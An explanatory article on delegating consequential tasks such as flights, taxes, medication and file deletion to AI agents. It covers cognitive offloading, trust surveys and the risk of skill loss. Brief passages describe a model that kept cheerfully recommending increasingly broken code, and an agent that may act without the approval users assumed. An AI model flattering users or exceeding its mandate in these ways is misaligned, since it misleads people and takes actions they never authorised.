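# Delegating consequential tasks to AI systems: errors, overreliance and the loss of skill and judgement

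## What it means to delegate a consequential task to an AI system

Delegating a task to an AI system means authorizing it to carry out the task on one's behalf, with some discretion over how to do it. People do this when they have software book their travel, prepare their tax return, answer their letters or clear out a hard drive. The delegator is the person who hands over the task and lives with the result. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or deleting files, rather than only answering questions. A task is consequential if a bad outcome would harm the delegator's health, finances, legal standing, work, data or relationships.

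The agent's discretion comes from how people give instructions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) note in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users make brief, loosely worded requests and leave the agent to interpret them, plan the work, choose the actions and decide how to report them. Someone who asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday has not said whether a six-hour layover is acceptable, whether the fare should include a suitcase or how early the flight can leave. The agent will decide each of these points, usually without asking.

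Some delegated tasks give the agent much more discretion than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it may break an objective into parts and pursue sub-goals of its own. Asking an agent to rename forty files by date is close to atomic execution, while asking it to tidy up the same folder is open-ended delegation.

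An agent's authority also has limits, at least in theory. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical work, counts an agent as delegated only while a mandate is in force. Under a mandate, the principal (the person the agent acts for) has transferred a limited capacity to perceive, decide and act, but has kept the authority that the mandate records. On this definition, what an agent may do does not depend on how it chooses its actions. An agent that has the password to a mailbox can send mail from it, but may do so only if the mandate covers sending. A one-line request seldom specifies these limits, so the principal and the agent can both act properly and still differ about what the principal allowed.

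### Using a tool, taking advice and delegating

A person who uses a tool specifies the steps and the tool performs them. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, built a web application for managing posts and user accounts that people could operate in two ways. They could find a post, open it and click to delete it, which is ordinary tool use. Or they could tell a built-in AI assistant to delete the post, and the assistant would find and remove it. The researchers count any use of a language-model agent that can act on outside systems as delegation, whatever the size of the task.

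A person who asks an AI system for advice still makes the decision and carries it out. People are more reluctant to let a system act for them than to consult it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 adults in the United States and Britain how three AI advisors responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Participants then considered new tasks and chose which advisor, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for their review, or allow to act for them. They rejected every advisor in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about acting.

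In the same experiment, when participants picked an advisor to ask about a dilemma, they most often chose one that argued from values they held but recommended the option those values did not favour (40% of selections). This preference weakened when the advisors had a role in a concrete task, and participants shifted towards advisors that also matched them on the decision. A plausible explanation is that people find disagreement useful when they still have to decide, but less welcome in a system that will act. The tasks were hypothetical and participants had nothing to lose, so the figures measure what people say they would permit.

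Advice and delegation can also overlap. A patient who takes whatever dose a chatbot names has handed over the decision, even though they still swallow the pill themselves. It therefore helps to separate instrumental delegation, which hands over carrying out a task, from cognitive delegation, which hands over the thinking. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly judged how much work an AI should execute separately from where consequential decisions should stay.

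### Four features of a consequential task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how it should be delegated, including its duration, its cost and the amount of private context it requires. The three that matter most to a person deciding whether to delegate are how severe a failure would be, whether its effects can be reversed, and how hard the result is to check. A fourth consideration is who would bear the loss.

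The size of the possible loss is judged by the worst result that could plausibly happen, which may be much worse than the usual one. Most wrongly booked flights lead to a fee, but a mistake in booking a flight to a visa interview can make the traveller miss the interview and lose a job.

**Reversibility.** Tomašev and colleagues classify executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible tasks, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible ones. As the email and database examples illustrate, many tasks consist of a long stretch of work that the delegator can undo, followed by one short step that they cannot.

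Some results of delegated tasks are easy to check. For example, a proof checker can test whether a formal mathematical proof is valid. Open-ended research has no such test, so somebody has to read it carefully. Much also depends on why the person delegated the task. Someone who delegates a job because it is tedious can usually recognise a bad result, but someone who delegates it for lack of expertise may also lack the expertise to judge the result.

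**Who bears the loss.** An accountant who botches a return can lose clients, a licence or a lawsuit, which gives the accountant a reason to be careful and the client some hope of compensation. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a right for account holders to let software act through their accounts. The authorisation would be revocable and limited in scope, and the account holder would remain the party to the contract, so a purchase by the agent would be the account holder's purchase. The proposal concerns what platforms should permit and does not settle whether a company that built a faulty agent should pay for the loss it causes. The delegator bears that loss until someone establishes that the company should.

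Four everyday tasks come out quite differently on these features.

| Task | Possible loss | Can the delegator undo it? | Can the delegator check it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight | Usually the fare or a change fee; more if the trip matters | Often, at a price or within a short cancellation period | Yes, in a minute: names, dates and airports | The delegator and any fellow travellers |
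| Filing a tax return | Unpaid tax, interest, penalties | In part: a corrected return may not remove the penalty | With difficulty: a wrong deduction looks like a right one | The taxpayer |
| Changing a medication dose | Serious injury or death with some drugs | The next dose, yes; a dose already taken, usually no | Rarely alone; a doctor or pharmacist often can | The patient |
| Deleting old files | Anything from nothing to irreplaceable records | Only with a backup or a recovery period | Yes, from a list beforehand; hardly at all afterwards | The delegator and anyone else who needs the files |

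For most people, the flight is the least serious case, mainly because the traveller can read the confirmation while there is still time to cancel. The medication change is the most serious because the possible loss is largest and the patient is poorly placed to spot the error. A mistake on the tax return mostly costs money, and the law usually offers some way to correct it, but the taxpayer may not learn of it until the tax authority writes years later.

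The word "old" makes deleting old files risky to delegate, even though it sounds like the most trivial of the four tasks. An agent can read the date on a file, but the date doesn't show whether the delegator still needs a ten-year-old contract or the only photographs of a relative. Once the agent has deleted a file, the best evidence of what it contained is gone too. If the agent first lists the files it plans to delete, the delegator can decide which to keep, and reading the list takes perhaps five minutes.

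An error rate therefore means little unless the four features are also known. If an agent gets one job in fifty wrong, a traveller who reads every confirmation and can cancel the same day loses a few minutes on a bad booking, while a person with no backup, whose agent deletes files without first listing them, loses the files it deletes by mistake.

It is unclear whether people sort their own tasks in this way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent and found that they gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Dizon and colleagues collected activity logs from 73 undergraduates as they worked through sixteen tasks that involved creating, reading, updating or deleting records. Among the students who had the assistant, they found no significant relationship between the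 type of operation and the decision to delegate, so students did not systematically keep the deletions for themselves. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. However, the records belonged to a test application and students lost nothing by deleting the wrong one, so the result may be due more to the absence of stakes than to indifference to them.

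### Chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot answers a question with text and leaves any further work to the user, while an AI agent does at least part of that work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for the user. The software that makes these actions possible is called "tools". A chatbot and an agent may use the same language model and differ in their tools and permissions. Developers can now add tools with little effort. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, lets a model find and call functions in other programs, and Dizon and colleagues used it to connect their assistant to an existing application with few changes. One chat window can therefore offer advice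 in one reply and delete a record in the next. It can also pass a request to another agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that refers a medical question to an agent with specialised medical knowledge.

Use is shifting in the same direction. In June 2026, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* described a move from chat and web search to delegated work. The change has gone furthest inside the AI companies. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces more than 85% of their AI output on Codex, its agent platform for coding and other work. That output is measured in tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. OpenAI sells Codex, and its staff are not typical users. An agent working through a long job also generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question,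 so the share of tokens overstates the share of tasks done on Codex.

### How reliable agents are now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. The March estimate was 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Such averages hide wide differences between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

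OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the improvement. The 46% figure therefore depends on both the agents and the people using them, who are among the most practised delegators. The other 54% of tasks did not necessarily end in damage. They include work in which a researcher had to step in, and an AI researcher who sees a failed experiment generally knows that it has failed.

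Evaluations from outside the company also find a gap between impressive capability and dependable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, met its standard for an employee. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

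The update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still sees improvement in evaluation design, rating newer models "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago it rated models clearly below it. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

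All of these measurements come from software and research, and from delegators who know the work well, so they don't include success rates for tax returns or medication doses. They are still a reason to expect uneven performance, with the weakest results where nobody can test the answer automatically, as is the case for much of the tax return and the medication change.

### How delegation can harm the delegator

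An agent may take a wrong action in the delegator's name, such as paying the wrong person or sending a message it should not have. Mittal and colleagues sort the failures that users report into 23 categories. A delegator may also act on a wrong answer even though they could have caught the error.

Other harms build up over many tasks. People who stop practising a skill may lose it, and people who delegate from the start may never acquire it. They may also lose judgement, the ability to decide what matters in a case and whether a result is good enough. People can suffer these losses even if the AI system performs every task correctly.

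## Handing over the execution and handing over the thinking

The risk that delegation poses to a person's judgement depends largely on which part of the task they hand over. In instrumental delegation, they set the goal and the standards, hand over the execution, and judge the result themselves. In cognitive delegation, they hand over the thinking: framing the problem, weighing the options, judging or deciding. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a flight they have already chosen is delegating instrumentally. Someone who asks it where to spend their holiday, and goes where it suggests, is delegating cognitively.

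The standards are what a result must meet to be good enough, such as a price limit or an arrival time, and the verdict is the decision to accept or reject the result. People keep the verdict as long as they have their own standards and remain free to reject what the AI produces, even if they never look at it. For example, a traveller who doesn't open the booking confirmation still knows what a correct booking would contain. But if they let the AI choose the destination, they have no standards of their own for judging that choice unless they had preferences before they asked.

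It is unclear how common cognitive delegation is. *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes growing numbers of people who consult generative AI about health, law, money and personal matters, but describes the evidence that they delegate their thinking to it as uneven. A chat log records the question and the answer but seldom shows how much thinking the person did afterwards.

### Published versions of the distinction

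Researchers have no settled names for handing over the execution and handing over the thinking, though several have drawn similar distinctions. In engineering, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed an early framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each stage anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For someone changing health insurer, an AI system might collect the available plans, estimate what each would cost in a typical year, pick one and submit the application. The person could also choose the plan themselves and leave the rest to the system.

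Gathering options takes judgement, as do analysing them and choosing between them. A system that collects insurance plans, for example, also decides which ones to leave out. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which concerns AI agents in social science, argues that every stage of a project includes both work to delegate and work to protect. The dividing line is whether someone could write the task down as rules or whether it needs tacit judgement. On that basis, the paper would let agents run analyses and synthesise the literature, let them only assist in formulating a research question, and leave what it calls field judgement to researchers. Its recommendation on literature synthesis is questionable, because deciding which studies deserve weight also takes judgement.

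*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) comes closest to separating instrumental from cognitive delegation. It distinguishes "execution locus", meaning who performs an operation such as searching, calculating or drafting, from "cognitive governance", meaning who sets the goal and criteria, chooses the next step, decides when to stop and makes the final judgement. Either can shift without the other. A person can leave most of the searching and writing to an AI system and still govern the work, or do many of the steps themselves while following the AI's framing and criteria. Ru therefore argues that a person's final click does not establish that they kept control. The article is theoretical, and Ru accepts that the framework should be reduced or changed if researchers cannot reliably tell its dimensions apart.

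A survey offers some evidence that people use AI in these different ways. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned 589 university students and early-career workers three times, at two-week intervals. They distinguish dependent offloading, in which people delegate the core thinking to AI ("I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly", as one statement on the scale reads), from autonomous offloading, in which people use AI to support thinking they still do themselves, for example by treating its suggestions as a starting point. Scores on the two scales barely correlated (r = 0.08), so the same person can do a lot of both. Dependent offloading correlated with "cognitive agency transfer", in which people hand over the governance of their thinking as well as its execution (r = 0.38), while autonomous offloading did not (r = −0.01).

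Respondents rated themselves on scales that the researchers wrote or adapted for the study. Some of the statements are also close in meaning, which may account for part of the correlation. For example, a respondent who prefers complete answers from AI would probably also agree that they increasingly rely on it to determine which information matters. The survey supports a distinction between how people use AI and how much they use it, but it can't establish that one habit causes the other.

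The term "cognitive delegation" already has narrower uses. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, reserve it for arrangements in which people progressively outsource their reasoning to a system. They propose testing people at intervals without the AI and dividing the change in performance by the time elapsed. If the result is negative, the arrangement counts as delegation. A single question about a pension can't count as cognitive delegation by that measure, which they have tried only in a simulation, but it can under the broader definition. *AI Sprints* (2025), on research methods, uses the term for letting a language model's positive responses steer the project, which it advises researchers to avoid altogether.

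### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading, a concept the psychologists Risko and Gilbert set out in 2016, means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as examples. Writing a shopping list is also cognitive offloading, though it involves no delegation. Delegating an hour of downloading bank statements to an agent saves the user a lot of time but very little thought.

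*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Risko and Gilbert's work as showing that offloading improves people's performance on the task at hand but reduces their unaided memory and skill for the material they offload. People also often base the decision to offload on mistaken beliefs about their own minds. Someone who underrates their memory, for instance, may write down things they would have remembered.

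Researchers disagree about how much the term "offloading" covers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) takes Risko and Gilbert to mean outsourcing a narrow, well-defined piece of mental work, such as the arithmetic in a larger problem, while the person keeps control of how to solve it. This is close to instrumental delegation. Cash and colleagues also use the term for handing over the whole problem. A finding about offloading may therefore concern a multiplication or an entire argument, and it is worth checking which before applying the finding elsewhere.

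Cash and colleagues illustrate the range of delegation with a student who has one maths problem to solve. The student might have an AI system submit the answer, review a solution it has produced, ask for a solution with an explanation, or ask only for a suggested approach. The suggestion saves the least work, but choosing the approach is the hard part of some problems. The student may carry out every later step correctly without having had the idea that made the problem solvable. The amount of work a person offloads is therefore a poor guide to whether they have delegated any thinking.

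### Handing over and checking

People often confuse what someone hands over with whether they check the result. Zhu and colleagues, for example, define dependent offloading to include both letting AI structure one's reasoning and accepting its answers with minimal evaluation, but a person can easily do one without the other. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, which involves both. A person can hand over either the execution or the thinking, and can either check the result or not, so there are four combinations.

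| | The person checks the result | The person does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Hands over the execution** | A freelancer lists twelve invoices to pay, has an agent prepare the transfers, and compares every amount and account number before releasing them | The freelancer gives the agent the same list and lets it pay without looking |
| **Hands over the thinking** | An employee asks an AI system whether to accept a job offer, then tests its reasons against the contract and a conversation with someone who works there | The employee asks the same question and resigns because the AI recommended it |

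The freelancer who doesn't check may pay the wrong account, but comparing the bank statement with the list will reveal the mistake, though perhaps too late to recover the money. The employee who resigns on the AI's recommendation has no similar record to check. If the new job goes badly, they may never learn whether the recommendation was unsound or they were just unlucky.

Checking also does more when a person has handed over thinking rather than execution. Comparing account numbers doesn't change how much of the work the agent does. An employee who tests the AI's reasons does some of the weighing themselves, and with enough testing the AI's answer becomes advice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accordingly hold that delegating part of a task can be beneficial while the user "retains evaluative control".

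Some checks on AI output are much less thorough than they look. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* describes students who let AI decide an assignment's direction, structure, argument or core language, and who may then edit the text superficially. Such a student may spend an hour editing without ever asking whether the argument is right. Ru makes a related point about a common sequence in which the AI generates a text and the person reads and submits it. One reader may judge the text by criteria they formed independently while another accepts the criteria the AI supplied, but an observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

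How easily a person can check an answer depends partly on where it comes from. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, summarises a scheme that sorts uses of language models by how much judgement the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on. A tenant who pastes in a lease and asks about the notice period can check the answer against the clause. If the tenant doesn't supply the lease, the answer's origin is uncertain, and it may describe another country's law. Mühlhoff argues that ethically defensible use requires people to keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently and be able to justify the decision.

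### Four hard cases

Most tasks mix execution and thinking, and a small change in the request can alter the mixture.

Whether delegation is instrumental depends on what the person needs from the task. A driver who follows satellite navigation to the dentist still chooses the destination and can easily tell whether they have arrived, so for that purpose the delegation is instrumental. But the driver has stopped doing the mental work of finding a route. Freire and colleagues cite a real-world experiment in which drivers with audiovisual guidance did worse than drivers with paper maps on measures of orientation and route recognition. People can therefore keep control of a trip and still learn less about the place they are driving through. For a trainee taxi driver who is supposed to learn the streets, the same device takes over the thinking that the training is meant to develop.

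An agent can fill in parts of a tax return by copying facts, such as the taxpayer's wage from a payslip. But somebody has to decide whether a laptop that the taxpayer also uses for films is a business expense, what share of it to claim, and whether to claim a doubtful deduction at all. The finished form contains only a total, with no sign that a more cautious reading would have produced a different one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a language model meets a term that has several legitimate readings. Its examples include "hate speech" in content moderation and "qualified" in hiring, but "business expense" can raise the same problem. A taxpayer can recover much of the judgement by asking the agent to list every entry that depended on an interpretation and then settling those entries personally.

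Someone who asks an AI system to write an apology letter may delegate only the wording, or the thinking as well. Suppose a man tells the AI to apologise to his sister for missing her exhibition, admit that he forgot and offer no excuse. He has done the thinking and delegated the wording. If he writes only that his sister is angry and he needs an apology, the AI has to supply what he did wrong, how sorry he is and a promise to do better. He can read the letter in a minute, and it may be better written than his own would be, but only he can tell whether it is true. He may also have needed to write it himself to work out what he was sorry for. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* based their preferences partly on the value of taking part in an activity themselves, as well as on trust and financial benefit.

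A person can carry out every step of an investment plan and still have delegated the thinking. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to invest their savings, gets a list of funds and percentages, and buys each fund by hand. The important decisions concern when they will need the money, how large a loss they could bear and whether they should pay off a debt first. If the chatbot assumed the answers, they did only the buying themselves. The plan is also hard to judge by its results, because a sound plan can lose money for years while a reckless one makes money. By contrast, an investor who has already chosen a fund and a monthly amount, and asks an agent to place the orders, hands over only the execution, even though the agent handles all the money.

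### How a vague instruction passes on judgement

An agent told only to "sort out my inbox" first has to decide whether a sorted inbox is an empty one, a labelled one, or one in which every question has an answer. It also has to decide how to judge which messages matter, which actions the request covers, since archiving, deleting, unsubscribing and replying would all count, and when the job is finished. These are the goal, the criteria, the next step and the stopping point, which together make up most of what Ru calls governance. The user has therefore handed over most of the decisions about the chore along with the chore itself, without realising it.

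*Agentivism* (2026), which proposes a theory of learning with AI, describes this kind of transfer in education. Delegation can preserve learning if the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable reasoning. It undermines learning when these functions "silently migrate to the system" and the learner mainly selects or accepts fluent outputs. In the inbox case, too, the user gives up these functions without deciding to, by leaving them out of the request.

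The user can take the judgement back by giving a more exact instruction. They might ask the agent to archive newsletters more than a month old, delete nothing and leave every message from a person where it is. The agent then has little to interpret beyond what counts as a newsletter. But the user has to spend several minutes thinking about their email, which they may have delegated the task to avoid. Mittal and colleagues consider some transfer of discretion unavoidable when people delegate in ordinary language. Purely instrumental delegation is therefore an ideal that real requests approach more or less closely.

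The agent could also ask for clarification. Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that agents should recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough in context that they ought to question the delegator or seek human verification. An agent managing an inbox could leave the most consequential decision to its owner by asking whether it may delete anything, but asking about every message would hand back the whole job. The agent must also notice the ambiguity, and the tax return shows that a choice can easily look like a routine entry.

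### The claim that cognitive delegation is more dangerous

Many writers on AI consider handing over the thinking more dangerous than handing over the execution. Their reasons can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. People can catch an AI's mistake only if they have something independent to compare the result with. This holds for many mistakes, though some become obvious without any comparison. A traveller whose agent booked the wrong day will find out at the airport.

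2. Instrumental delegation leaves people with that point of comparison, and cognitive delegation can remove it. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* warns that researchers who delegate everything may publish errors they cannot detect. The author of *AI Sprints* recounts persisting with an unworkable software project because the model kept cheerfully recommending code that was increasingly broken. In theoretical work, the essay adds, a researcher may drift towards the frameworks that dominate the model's training data without any visible error. This premise assumes that people had sound standards to begin with. A taxpayer who knows no tax law gives up little ability to spot errors by asking an AI system to interpret it.

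3. A mistake about the goal or the standards spreads further than a mistake in execution. If an investment plan carries too much risk, every later purchase under it will be wrong, however accurately the agent places the orders. This is usually true, but an agent that applies one faulty command to ten thousand files can spread an execution error just as widely.

4. Thinking skills weaken without practice, and people have little warning that it is happening. Cash and colleagues expect that people who offload the relevant thinking entirely to AI will learn skills less well or lose those they have. They add that the damage may be limited to the particular skills people offload, and that basic abilities such as working memory may be more resilient. On the lack of warning, Zhu and colleagues found that dependent and autonomous offloading had the same correlation with immediate benefits such as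 speed and ease (r = 0.22 for each).

The history of calculators bears on the premise about practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports a decline in retained knowledge with generative AI and argues that calculators avoided this because they left the reasoning to the student. That explanation fits the argument well, but the difference could also arise because schools have had decades to work out when students should put calculators away and only a few years to do the same with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* leaves open whether generative AI breaks with the older pattern.

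The premises make a reasonable case that errors in delegated thinking are harder to notice and that delegating thinking is more likely to weaken a person's own abilities, but they don't establish that it causes the larger loss in any given case. A couple buying a house may choose the property, agree the price and ask an AI agent only to transfer the deposit. If the agent sends it to the wrong account and the bank can't recover it, they may lose their savings and the house, although they delegated none of the thinking. The harm depends on how severe the failure is and how likely it is to be reversed, and neither depends on how much thinking the couple delegated.

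Handing over some of the thinking can also leave a person better off. A patient whose doctor has diagnosed migraine might describe the symptoms to an AI system and ask what else could explain them. If it names a condition the doctor had not considered, the patient can raise it at the next appointment and the doctor can order a test. The AI has done some of the thinking by helping to frame the problem, and the decision improves because a qualified person examines the suggestion before anyone acts on it. A patient who changed their medication based on the AI's answer alone would be taking a serious risk.

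*Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, which compares AI agents with human delegates and outside suppliers, argues that delegating to an agent is not inherently wise or reckless, and that the task and the controls matter. They also matter in choosing between instrumental and cognitive delegation. Someone who lets a chatbot pick tonight's film hands over the whole decision but risks only a dull evening. A couple may risk all their savings by letting an agent wire a deposit, even though they hand over only a few keystrokes.

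## Why people hand tasks over and how reliance grows

People decide whether to delegate a task before they know how it will turn out, so they have to go by how the task looks to them and what they believe about the system. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, group these considerations into four factors:

- Motivation is how much the person wants to do the task themselves, whether because they enjoy it, want to master it or consider it important.
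- Difficulty is what the task demands in effort, training, creativity and social skill, set against the person's confidence that they can do it.
- Risk combines the chance of failure, the harm a failure would do and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- Trust is the belief that the system can do the task reliably and will act in the person's interests. It also covers how much the person needs the system to explain itself.

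Suppose a man has had headaches for three weeks and is thinking of asking an AI system for a diagnosis instead of seeing a doctor. He cares about the answer but doesn't want to learn how to diagnose headaches, so he has little motivation to do the work himself. The task is also far too difficult for him, so somebody else has to do it, and the AI is quicker to reach than a doctor. His trust may rest on good answers to earlier questions about recipes and phone settings, which are little evidence of how well the system diagnoses headaches. Risk is the hardest factor for him to assess, because the cause could be tension or a tumour and he needs the diagnosis to know which.

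Lubars and Tan asked people in the United States how much AI involvement they wanted in similar cases, on a scale from 1 (a person does the task alone) to 4 (the AI does it alone). Diagnosing flu averaged 2.4 and diagnosing cancer 2.0, while explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options to a patient averaged 1.4. Respondents wanted less AI involvement in diagnosing the more serious disease, but they already knew which disease it was. The man with headaches would need a diagnosis before he could decide on the same basis.

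### Trust counts for more than risk

The full survey covered 100 tasks and produced 992 usable responses, about half on tasks respondents would do themselves and half on tasks they would give to an expert. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the machine's ability (r = 0.52 for personal tasks and 0.59 for expert ones). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. Lubars and Tan found no significant correlation between willingness to delegate and any measure of risk or motivation after correcting for the number of tests they ran. None of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured full automation.

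Motivation still seems to matter in some cases. Reading a bedtime story to one's child scored 1.8 and scheduling an important business meeting scored 3.0, although respondents considered the meeting riskier. But each task had only about five ratings, and the survey predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who would let a machine do a task will also tend to say they trust it, so part of the correlation with trust may be the same opinion expressed twice.

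A newer survey covering AI agents, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, had similar results. Between April and July 2026, researchers questioned 289 US adults who had experience with AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each participant one randomly chosen scenario per area. Participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

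Travel had the highest average (2.40), followed by communication (2.37), even though a sent message is hard to take back. Physical health averaged 1.95 and mental health 1.51. People were divided on personal finance. They wanted the AI to do everything in 17% of responses and nothing in 19%.

Trust was again the strongest predictor. With the other measured factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale was associated with people wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference, nor did how much the task affected the long-term well-being of participants or people they cared about.

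That last result resembles Lubars and Tan's finding on risk. Once the analysis had allowed for differences between the nine areas, trust in the agent predicted participants' choices much better than the consequences did. Participants still took account of what was at stake, as they were clearly more cautious about health than about travel. But trust is a weak safeguard for consequential tasks, particularly as it also predicts whether people accept wrong answers.

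### The wish to keep the final say

The researchers conclude that people often favour letting AI do much of a task while they keep oversight or final authority, but their counts give this limited support. They sorted 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, and an answer could fall into several categories. About 66% asked for help or guidance, and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the participant. One of these participants wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

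However, the question did not mention approval, and many participants may have taken it for granted. Far more people insist on approval when a survey asks about it directly. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,442 Australian adults by the market research firm Conjointly. Half would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking with them first. Only 25% would let one add items to a shopping list unsupervised, and that was the most accepted activity.

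The Australian sample included many people with no interest in agents, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that people want a veto when asked about one but often don't mention it when they describe a job in their own words. Users also instruct agents in their own words, and if they don't mention approval, an agent may assume it has permission to act.

### What people do when they have the choice

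Dizon and colleagues recorded students' behaviour rather than their opinions in an experiment with a web application. Students who had an AI assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update. Cautious students would be expected to use it less for deletions than for updates, but the differences between types of operation could be due to chance.

The researchers call their result on risk inconclusive. Only 25 of the 73 students could choose freely between the assistant and the ordinary interface. Another 25 were told to use the assistant as much as possible, and the remaining 23 had no assistant. The message count also doesn't show whether a request was careful or careless.

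Students told to rely on the assistant used it only modestly more than those who chose freely, and some barely used it. As a group, they averaged 47 seconds and 5.7 clicks a task, compared with 48 seconds and 10 clicks for students without the assistant. If this holds elsewhere, people may delegate to save effort even when it doesn't save time.

In the survey of 289 adults, preferences varied widely with the task, but in the experiment, use of the assistant depended heavily on the individual. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. The experiment used sixteen operations on one test application, which have far more in common than survey tasks such as booking a flight and seeking emotional support. Dizon and colleagues suspect that some people are more disposed to trust machines, but they did not measure trust.

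### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier research on algorithms produced two findings that seem to conflict. People tend to rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans (algorithm aversion). They also tend to give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's (algorithm appreciation).

The literature review in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* attributes much of the conflict to the nature of the task. People rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective to them than for tasks that seem objective. They also resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them. The same person may therefore let an AI system convert currencies without hesitation but refuse its help in choosing a reading for a funeral.

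People also develop this kind of aversion only if they notice the mistake. A taxpayer whose agent claims an invalid deduction will count the return as a success until the tax authority objects.

### How good results lead to less checking

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) follows older research on automation in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In that research, the aim is for people to accept a system's correct output and reject its incorrect output. To do this, they need to know how often the system fails, and a run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

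Suppose an agent gets one job in fifty wrong and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes thirty jobs in a row correctly is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so more than half of the people who give it thirty jobs will never have seen it fail. Many of them will conclude that checking is a waste of time, and for minor tasks they may be right. At five minutes a check, finding one error takes over four hours on average, which is too long for restaurant bookings. But someone who has stopped checking restaurant bookings may also stop checking bank transfers, where a single error can do far more harm than losing four hours.

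### The habit cycle

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, describe how routine use could turn into dependence. People who trust an AI system use it more often. With repetition, they begin to turn to it automatically for any problem, before trying to think the problem through. They then get less practice and become less able to do the work alone, which makes handing over the next task more attractive. The researchers call this a possible "cognitive debt cycle", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that quick fixes in software create later.

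Each decision to delegate can be reasonable, because it saves effort immediately, while the drawbacks appear later. A manager who has an AI system write every difficult email may find after a year that writing one unaided takes longer and feels more unpleasant than it used to. Delegating would then save her more effort than it did at the start, even if the AI had not improved.

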